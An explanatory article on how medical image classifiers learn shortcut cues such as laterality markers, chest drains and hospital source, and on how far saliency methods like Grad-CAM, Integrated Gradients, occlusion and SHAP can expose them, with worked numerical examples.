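# Saliency maps and other explanations of medical image classifiers: how reliably they reveal shortcut features

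## Shortcuts, saliency maps and what an audit has to show

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the image is to show a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of images that already carry a diagnosis, then compare its scores with the diagnoses on images held back from training. If most of the pneumonia patients in the collection came from one hospital, the classifier can do well on this test by recognising how that hospital labels its films, while making little use of the lungs. Such cues are called shortcuts. Auditors commonly look for them with a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that influenced the score. How much an auditor can conclude from the map depends on the kind of cue the classifier has learned and on what the auditor is trying to establish.

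### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Many medical classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that slide small filters across the image. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones respond to larger arrangements of these. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested a typical example, a pneumonia classifier, across three American hospital systems. It shrinks every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through a network with almost seven million adjustable parameters, and outputs one number per diagnosis.

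That number, z, is the log odds: the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the diagnosis. It converts to a probability p and back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Adding 2 to z multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. This raises a probability from 50% to 88%, or from 1% to about 7%. The network's last layer computes z as a weighted sum of features, so a cue's effect is easier to compare across patients in log odds than in percentages.

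Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the disease is present and −ln(1 − p) when it is absent. The slope of this penalty with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for disease and 0 for none. Nothing in the formula refers to the place in the image that the prediction came from, so a lead letter in the corner reduces the penalty as much as a patch of infected lung if it predicts the label equally well. Once an easy cue has brought p close to y, the slope is nearly zero, and training does little to make the network learn anything harder. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues likewise argue in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (2020) that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate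 Layer Knowledge Distillation*, call the general preference for easy cues "simplicity bias". Radiographs probably make this bias worse because, as Zech and colleagues point out, shrinking the image removes valuable findings, while a thick tube or a bold letter remains visible.

Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

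### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Of the many rules that fit the training images, shortcuts are those that also work on new images from the same source but fail on images from a different source. Writers on medical imaging often use the word for the cue instead of the rule, which is more convenient when examining images. In this sense, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so a classifier that relies on it can fail elsewhere.

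A hypothetical example shows why the standard test cannot detect a shortcut. Hospital A has a large intensive-care unit and contributes 1,800 radiographs, 900 of which show pneumonia. Hospital B sees mostly outpatients and contributes 8,200, of which 100 show pneumonia. Radiographers at both hospitals place a lead letter beside the patient to mark left or right, but the two hospitals use different typefaces. A classifier ignores the lungs and gives every image with A's letter the same high score and every image with B's letter the same low score. A's letter appears on 90% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If one image is drawn at random from each group, the classifier scores the pneumonia image higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

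The developers set aside a random fifth of the images for testing. These have the same mixture of letters and diagnoses as the training images, so the AUROC is again near 0.90. A classifier that relied on the lungs could score the same. At a third hospital, where every film carries the same letter, the AUROC of the classifier that relies on the letter falls to 0.5. It would also have been 0.5 on the images from hospital A or hospital B alone, if anyone had scored them separately.

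In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sorting images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. The Indiana figure is rough because it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases.

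A second experiment isolated the cause better by varying only how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals, while keeping the size and overall pneumonia rate of the training sets the same. With a balanced split, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut, and its AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

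*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) shows the general pattern of shortcut learning in a causal diagram. A third factor influences both the disease label and a second attribute, the image contains signs of both, and the classifier infers the disease from the attribute. In one test case, the disease is pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the attribute is the patient's sex.

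### What a chest radiograph contains besides the chest

Air appears dark on a radiograph and bone appears white. The image also shows several features around and over the anatomy that are irrelevant to the diagnosis but may well predict it.

The lead letter in the example is a laterality marker. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives the accepted standard, which is that the radiographer puts a marker that blocks X-rays into the field before the exposure, though digital systems also allow staff to add one afterwards. The marker's shape and position vary from site to site. The borders of the image also vary, depending on the area the radiographer exposed, any black padding or printed text, and how much of the shoulders and arms is in the frame.

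Projection is the direction of the X-ray beam. In a PA (posteroanterior) image, the beam travels from back to front, usually with the patient standing against the detector. In an AP (anteroposterior) image, it travels from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Staff take AP images when they use a portable machine on someone lying in bed. Patients who cannot get to the radiology department tend to be sicker, so projection predicts many diagnoses. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and 60.5% of them were portable AP films.

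A chest drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out of the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors insert one to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and many pneumothorax images in public collections were taken after this treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues' own model showed a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, but three of the five images they looked at had an unlabelled drain.

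The drain also shows that a shortcut can fail within the same hospital. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, and Zech and colleagues observe that a model exploiting common medical practice may generalise well. But it would miss the emergency patient whose lung has just collapsed and who has no drain yet, when the diagnosis matters most. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an extreme case, a training set of 576 radiographs with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. No measure of accuracy on such data can distinguish a model that detects pneumothorax from one that detects drains.

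### Where a cue lies, and who can see it

A localised cue occupies a small part of the image, and a diffuse cue extends over much or all of it. Some cues of each kind are visible to people and some are not, but discussions of saliency maps often conflate a cue's extent with its visibility.

| | Visible to a person | Invisible to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Localised** | Laterality marker, chest drain | One slightly altered pixel |
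| **Diffuse** | Projection, inverted grey scale | Race, faint scanner noise |

The single-pixel shortcut comes from laboratory experiments, cited by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a network based its decision on one predictive pixel and ignored all other evidence. Race is the best-documented cue that is spread across the image rather than confined to one place, as a marker is. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and obtained AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. They divided chest radiographs into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference to performance, while in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image.

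In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 chest radiographs. They did fairly well on sex, much less well on age, and barely better than guessing on race. Sex on a chest radiograph is thus diffuse but largely visible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives sex as an example of an attribute that is visually opaque to humans. That may be true of brain scans, but it is hard to reconcile with the radiologists' results on chest radiographs.

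A visible shortcut can also go unnoticed. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable scanners came from a different manufacturer from those on the wards, and the archive stored the emergency department's images in inverted grey scale, with air white instead of black. Zech and colleagues learned of this only when they went through images by hand, after their network had classified images from the two departments by source without error.

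An attribute such as scanner type can involve both localised and diffuse cues, so knowing that a model responds to it reveals little about what the cue looks like. In the Spanish data of Pedersen and colleagues, images from one of the two scanner types have an "R" in the corner and may also have a distinctive noise pattern throughout. The team could not tell which of the two their model had responded to.

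### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's internal features, typically by training a small second classifier on them. It relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes its prediction. A model can encode a lot of information that it never uses for its task, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

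Kim and colleagues could predict a patient's sex from the features of six image models with an AUROC of 0.942. They then subtracted everything in the features that varied linearly with sex and retrained the final disease classifier on what remained, and its AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes. The removal was incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97, and a retrained classifier can compensate by using other features. The experiment still shows that being able to predict an attribute accurately from a model's features is weak evidence that the model uses it.

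Reliance is easier to measure when the cue can be pasted into an image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with it. They add the cue and measure the share of images that the model then assigns to that class. They treat the model as reliant on the cue if the share is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every cue they tested.

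### Three questions to put to a saliency map

An attribution method scores each pixel or region of an image for its influence on the model's output. Some methods calculate how sharply the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, while others cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. A saliency map displays the scores as a heat map over the image, usually with warm colours for high influence. Each map describes one model's prediction for one diagnosis on one image, so any statement about the model's general behaviour is an inference from many maps.

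An auditor may want saliency maps to suggest a shortcut nobody had thought of, confirm one that somebody suspects, or show that the model has none.

The standard of evidence can be low when a saliency map is used only to suggest possible shortcuts. If the map highlights a corner that turns out to be harmless, the auditor has lost only a few hours. But the cue has to appear in the images under inspection, and the auditor has to recognise it as odd. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for knee arthritis and does not know that it depends on a hospital tag. In their tests, explanations did not reliably alert people in that position. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations often do contain information about the shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell from the explanations alone whether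 a model relied on a planted cue. It did much better than chance, though often by using differences too subtle for a human viewer to notice.

To check whether a model relies on a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing saliency maps on images that contain the cue, for the diagnosis associated with it. Even then, a map can highlight a cue that the model does not rely on, and the auditor needs to know how often that happens. The direct test of reliance is to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

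Showing that a classifier uses no shortcut is far harder, because the claim covers every cue, including those that no one has named or can see. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of classifiers rely on a shortcut, and that maps look suspicious for 90% of those and 10% of the others. A suspicious map then raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 79%, and a clean one lowers it to about 5%. If the false alarm rate is 50% instead of 10%, a suspicious map raises the probability only to 44%. If the shortcut is diffuse and maps reveal it in just 10% of cases, with false alarms also at 10%, a clean map leaves the probability at 30%.

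## Choosing and computing an attribution map

A dozen or more attribution methods are in common use, and two methods can give quite different scores for the same model and image. Often neither is wrong, because they measure different things. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, calls methods gradient-based if they use small changes to the input and removal-based if they remove part of it.

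The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier computes the log odds of pneumonia from two numbers, the brightness m of the laterality marker and the opacity l of the lung:

z = 4m + 2l

For this image, m = 1 and l = 0.5, so z = 5, which gives a probability of 99.3%. The marker contributes 4 of the 5 units and the lung 1. A real network with a 224-by-224 input has 50,176 pixel values instead of two, but the formulas are the same.

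### Slopes at the image

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image x it behaves almost as if it were:

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,  where gᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ

The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel i, and the map shows its absolute value. Backpropagation, the routine that computes slopes during training, computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, so the map takes little more computation than a prediction. The gradient is 4 for the marker and 2 for the lung.

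These numbers measure how the score would change if someone altered the image slightly, not how much each feature contributed to the score. The marker's slope is 4 even on an image with no marker (m = 0), so a gradient map can highlight an empty corner. The slope can also be zero for a cue that matters a great deal. Suppose the marker's contribution rises to 4 by m = 0.5 and stays there. At m = 1, the marker still contributes 4 of the score's 5 units, but its slope is zero. This effect is called saturation, and it happens in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of a photograph classifier as the picture fades in from black, and the score for the correct class climbs early and then barely changes.

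Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to N copies of the image and averages their gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ gᵢ(x + εₙ)

SmoothGrad measures the typical slope in a neighbourhood of the image and takes N times as much computation as one gradient. The MICCAI Educational Challenge's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for a medical imaging conference, uses 20 copies of a chest radiograph and noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. It averages absolute slopes, whereas the formula above averages signed ones and lets opposite slopes cancel, so two SmoothGrad programs may produce different maps. The marker-and-lung model has the same slopes everywhere, so the result is again 4 and 2. SmoothGrad does little for a saturated cue unless the noise reaches beyond the flat region, and noise of 0.08 will almost never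 push m from 1 to below 0.5. The added noise may also hide a shortcut that consists of faint scanner noise.

Guided backpropagation gives a crisper picture by changing the backward pass. Most networks contain ReLU units, which output their input a if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation passes a slope r back through such a unit only where a was positive. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, instead passes r back only where r itself is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

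r_in = r_out × [a > 0] × [r_out > 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Computing the map still takes one backward pass, but the result is no longer the slope of anything the model computes, and it is hard to say what it measures about the model. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computed such maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals and got nearly identical pictures. The maps for pneumonia and an enlarged heart will therefore probably look similar too. The method also discards negative evidence. If a marker typical of healthy outpatients contributes −4 through a ReLU unit, its score is zero.

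### From a baseline to the image

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring slopes along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′, which stands for the absence of any evidence, and blend it gradually into the real image x. They compute the gradient at each step, average the gradients, and multiply by how far each pixel has moved:

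IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of zero, the marker gets (1 − 0) × 4 = 4 and the lung gets (0.5 − 0) × 2 = 1. The lung's score falls from 2 to 1 because Integrated Gradients measures how much the opacity contributed, and the image has only half a unit of opacity. In the version where the marker's effect levels off, the slope is 8 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 4, so the marker still scores 4.

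The scores add up to the change in output between baseline and image:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = z(x) − z(x′)

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. As α increases, z changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂z/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in z. In the example, the attributions 4 and 1 add up to the change in z, 5 − 0.

Completeness also lets the auditor check the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the error is larger, the auditor should add steps. Passing the check does not prove that the total is divided correctly, since scores of 1 for the marker and 4 for the lung would also add up to 5. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from further axioms that their method was the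 natural choice. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from different sets of axioms.

The choice of baseline matters far more than the number of steps. If the baseline already contains the marker (m′ = 1, l′ = 0), the marker gets (1 − 1) × 4 = 0 and the lung still gets 1. Completeness holds because the output rises only from 4 to 5. Both sets of scores are correct, since the marker explains most of the prediction compared with an empty image but none of it compared with a film that has the same marker and a clear lung. An auditor who picks the baseline carelessly can therefore miss a shortcut even when the calculation is correct.

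Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and on which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image. A black baseline works reasonably well for photographs, but black has a meaning on a radiograph. A pneumothorax shows up as a black space beside the lung, so a black baseline gives its darkest part an attribution close to zero. A lead marker is white, so it gets the largest possible multiplier. On images stored in inverted grey scale, like those from the emergency department at Mount Sinai, the marker is black and its attribution is close to zero instead. In code, a baseline of all zeros may not be black. The MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial rescales its images to run from −1 to 1, which makes zero mid-grey.

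*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the image avoids the need to choose one colour, but it favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. On a radiograph, this should favour letters and edges and hide cues that survive blurring, such as overall brightness or the outline of the body. A baseline of random noise does not favour fine detail, but a few of its pixels will match the image by chance, and these get scores near zero.

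Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the single baseline by averaging over many. Their method, Expected Gradients, repeatedly draws a reference image x′ from the training data and a random point α along the path:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The scores now add up to the output minus the average output on the reference images, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out. Suppose half the reference images have the marker and the mean lung opacity across the whole set is 0.25. The marker gets 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the lung gets 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If 90% of the reference images have the marker, its score drops to 0.4, although the model has not changed. Expected Gradients thus measures how an image differs from the reference set, so a shortcut that is common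 in that set gets a low score. Auditors who suspect a marker can use reference images without it, which restores its score to 4.

Each draw requires one gradient, and Erion and colleagues used 100 draws. With the same number of gradients, the total converges more slowly than for Integrated Gradients, because the sampling must cover the reference images as well as the path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) states that this sampling method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is a drawback when looking for shortcuts in the background.

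### Handing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output without a series of intermediate images. It starts with the score z at the last layer and hands it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j in the next layer with weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is:

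Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In the example, this rule divides the 5 into 4 for the marker and 1 for the lung. Computing the map takes about one backward pass. A unit with zero activation receives nothing, so this map also shows nothing at input pixels stored as zero.

The denominator in the LRP formula can come close to zero, so users choose among several modified rules to keep the scores stable. The map then depends on the rules as well as the model. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. A difference between two models' LRP maps may therefore come from how the networks are built, even if both rely on the same cues to the same degree.

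### Grad-CAM and the size of a marker

Grad-CAM works on the features in a late layer of the network, not on the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps Aᵏ, each a small grid showing where the network detected some pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues weight each feature map by the average slope of the output with respect to its cells, add the maps together, and keep only the positive part:

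αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Z is the number of cells in the grid. The resulting map shows which regions contain features that raise the score for the chosen diagnosis. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Unlike guided backpropagation, it gives clearly different maps for different classes.

The drawback is low resolution. DenseNet-121 is a standard network for chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) chose it for the COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, partly because earlier work on radiographs had used it so widely. The network reduces a 224-by-224 image to a final grid of 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. On a film 35 cm wide and 43 cm high, that block is about 5 cm by 6 cm. A marker letter 1.5 cm high covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels, or one sixteenth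 of the block.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which turns a single active cell into a smooth blob up to 64 pixels wide. The smoothness makes the map look more precise than it is. A bright upper corner could be due to the marker, a line of printed text, the border of the film or the patient's shoulder. Even the 32 by 32 pixel block beneath a cell is only an approximate location, because each feature in the last layer draws on a much larger area of the image.

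Grad-CAM can pick up small cues even though its cells are coarse. DenseNet-121 averages its final feature maps over the grid and takes a weighted sum. In such a network, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU adds up to the log odds, apart from a constant term and a scaling factor. Suppose the marker contributes 4 units to the score, all in one cell, and the lung contributes 1 unit, spread evenly over ten cells. Each lung cell then holds 0.1, one fortieth of the marker's cell. The auditor will see a hot corner where the marker is and almost nothing over the lung, although the lung supplied a fifth of the score. The same contribution spread over all 49 cells would be even fainter.

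The ReLU removes any region that lowers the score, so a marker that leads the model to classify a film as healthy is missing from the pneumonia map. To find it, the auditor has to compute a second map for −z. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that the maps become less class-specific at earlier layers. They also multiply Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get a sharp, class-specific map, but its fine lines still come from guided backpropagation and have the weaknesses already described.

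### Covering parts of the image

Removal-based methods need no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the plainest of them, occlusion, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They cover a region R, run the model again, and record the fall in the output:

S_R = z(x) − z(x with R covered)

Covering the marker with zeros lowers the log odds by 4, and covering the lung opacity lowers them by 1. Many programs record the fall in probability instead. Covering the marker lowers the probability from 99.3% to 73.1%, a loss of 26 percentage points. Covering only the lung opacity lowers it from 99.3% to 98.2%, a loss of one point. The ratio between the two effects rises from 4 to 1 to 23 to 1 because the same change in log odds changes the probability less near 100%.

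Occlusion directly measures how the model's output changes when a region is hidden, which makes it easy to interpret, but it is slow. The MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial moves an 8-by-8 patch across a 64-by-64 image in steps of 4 pixels, which takes 225 predictions. The same settings on a 224-by-224 image take 3,025. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed 13 methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per image, Integrated Gradients about half a second and occlusion 11 seconds. A larger patch saves time but gives a coarser map. Choosing a fill colour raises the same problems as choosing a baseline. A grey square on a radiograph may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the square itself.

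Occlusion also misses redundant cues. If a film carries both a lead letter and a printed one, and the model needs only one of them, covering just one does not change its output. Diffuse cues are redundant across the whole image, as the cues to race were in Gichoya and colleagues' grid experiment.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers several regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar brightness, and makes many copies with random superpixels blanked out. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, choosing the weights wⱼ to minimise:

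Σₙ πₙ (z(xₙ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼvₙⱼ)²

Here vₙⱼ is 1 if copy n still shows superpixel j and 0 if not, πₙ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and practical versions add a penalty on large weights. With the marker and the lung as the two superpixels, the four possible copies have log odds of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the fitted weights are 4 for the marker and 1 for the lung. LIME finds the linear rule that best imitates the model near this image. It took 1.5 seconds per image in Nishankar and colleagues' tests. The weights depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall, and if one superpixel covers both the marker and the shoulder, LIME can't separate their effects. A second run with different random copies can also give different weights.

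SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its scores from game theory. Imagine revealing the regions of an image one at a time in random order and noting how much the output changes at each step. A region's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other regions, n is the number of regions, and z(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible. The marker gets 4 and the lung gets 1 in either order. Shapley values satisfy completeness and share credit between redundant cues. The computation grows very fast with the number of regions. Even the 49 blocks of a 7-by-7 grid have more than 500 trillion subsets, so software has to sample. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single ordering takes 10,000 predictions for a 100-by-100 image scored pixel by pixel. Many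 of the partly visible images are also unlike anything in the training data.

The table compares four methods on the marker in three versions of the model. In the last version, the image contains two markers, and either one is enough to add 4 to the log odds.

| Method | Effect proportional to brightness | Effect levels off | Two markers, either is enough (score for each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 |
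| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different attributions when the model needs two cues together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice as somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle it.

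### Vision transformers and medical foundation models

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In each block of the network, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the others. Many of these models also have a class token, which gathers information from the patches and which the last layer uses to predict the diagnosis. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME work on such a network without changes. Grad-CAM requires arranging the patch tokens back into a grid, which is 14 by 14 for 16-pixel patches on a 224-by-224 image. Nishankar and colleagues had to take the features from just before the last block, because the output of a standard transformer depends only on the final class token, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient.

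Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, and attention rollout turns them into a map. It combines the attention matrices A_L of successive layers, adding the identity matrix I because each token also carries its own content forward:

R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_{L−1}

The rollout map is the class token's row of the final matrix, and it shows where information could have come from. The formula doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so a model that scores 14 findings gives the same map for every finding in an image. *TinyViT-Batten* (2025), which applies a transformer to children's brain scans, warns that raw attention maps can be diffuse and may not highlight the important regions. A version of rollout that uses gradients did not do much better in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), where its maps were more scattered than Grad-CAM's on blood cell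 and breast ultrasound images.

AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to attention. Where two quantities are multiplied, it assigns half of the relevance to each, and it replaces the softmax function, which normalises the attention weights, with a linear approximation. Its published rules cover only standard attention, and Nishankar and colleagues left it out for the other six transformers in their comparison. Even on standard designs, the relevance assigned to the pixels may not add up to the model's score, so the total is worth checking. *AtomEx* (2026) applied AttnLRP to chest X-ray transformers and found that, on average, only 48% of the log odds for effusion and 17% for edema (fluid in the lungs) reached the pixels. Integrated Gradients also missed its total by a large margin. A heat map does not show this shortfall, because its colours look the same whether they account for all of the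 score or a sixth of it.

Experience with convolutional networks is a poor guide to choosing an attribution method here. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the map's brightest point fell on the labelled object, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. They tested everyday photographs, so the rankings may not carry over to radiographs, but medical images are unlikely to make the methods more consistent.

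Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. If a small classifier sits on top of a general image model, the auditor can send gradients through both and explain the log odds as usual. Models such as MedCLIP instead output a similarity score between the image and a sentence, so the map also depends on how the sentence is worded. *MATEX* (2026) makes maps for such models by combining attention rollout with gradients and with information from clinical text about where findings usually occur. This may give clinicians tidier maps, but it is risky for an audit because shifting the scores towards the expected anatomy can shift them away from a marker.

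Generative models such as Google's MedGemma answer questions in words, so the quantity to explain is the probability of the answer. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on six of these models. It kept only questions where editing the finding out of the radiograph reversed the model's answer and editing the rest of the image did not, which established the region the answer depended on. On the largest region set, the overlap between the highlighted area and the true region was 12% for Integrated Gradients, 22% for occlusion and 34% for Grad-CAM. A gradient-weighted form of attention reached 39%, but only by highlighting almost everything. Some of the poor results come from using a fixed brightness threshold. Tuning it raised the average overlap for Integrated Gradients across three datasets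 from 13% to 26%.

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, reached 54%. It blacks out named anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls. It is less suitable for finding shortcuts because its list of regions contains only anatomy. If blacking out a listed region never lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image, and this would happen with a model that relied on a letter outside the anatomical boxes. An auditor could add the corners and borders of the film to the list, which would make the method equivalent to occlusion with sensibly chosen patches.

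### What to record

Others can reproduce a map or compare it with another only if the auditor records a few choices, several of which are software defaults.

The first choice is which of the model's outputs to explain. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's network had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings, and each has its own map. Many programs explain whichever class the model predicted, so a folder of maps may mix explanations of different diagnoses. Researchers should record which output they explained and whether they used its log odds or its probability. In a model where the classes compete, the probability of one class can rise merely because the evidence for another has fallen, so Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score.

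For Integrated Gradients, the auditor should record the baseline in the units the network receives, the model's output on that baseline, the number of steps and the gap in the completeness check. In place of a single baseline, the auditor should record the set of reference images for Expected Gradients, and the fill colour and patch size for occlusion. For Grad-CAM, the auditor should record the layer and the size of its grid.

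The signs of attribution scores deserve more attention than they usually get. Taking the absolute value gives a marker that raises the predicted odds of pneumonia the same colour as one that lowers them. It can also hide structure within a finding. When Sundararajan and colleagues mapped a classifier for diabetic eye disease, scores were positive at the rims of lesions and negative inside them, which suggested that the network was responding to the lesions' boundaries.

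Colour scaling can change what a map appears to show without changing any of the scores. Suppose Integrated Gradients spreads the marker's 4 units evenly over its 64 pixels and the lung's 1 unit evenly over 10,000 pixels, so each marker pixel gets 0.0625 and each lung pixel gets 0.0001. If the software scales the colours to the highest value, the lung is 625 times fainter than the marker and disappears. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* instead caps the scores at the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate. The top 1% of a 224-by-224 image is about 500 pixels, far more than the marker occupies, so the cap falls at the lung's value and both regions get the same colour. The scores in each region sum to 4 and 1 under either scheme.

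## Reading a map that highlights text or image edges

Laterality markers, printed text and film borders have no clinical meaning, so an auditor who sees them highlighted on a saliency map will quickly suspect a shortcut. In the best-known success of saliency maps in medical imaging, DeGrave and colleagues saw cues of this kind highlighted in maps of COVID-19 classifiers, suspected that the classifiers relied on them, and tested this by editing the radiographs.

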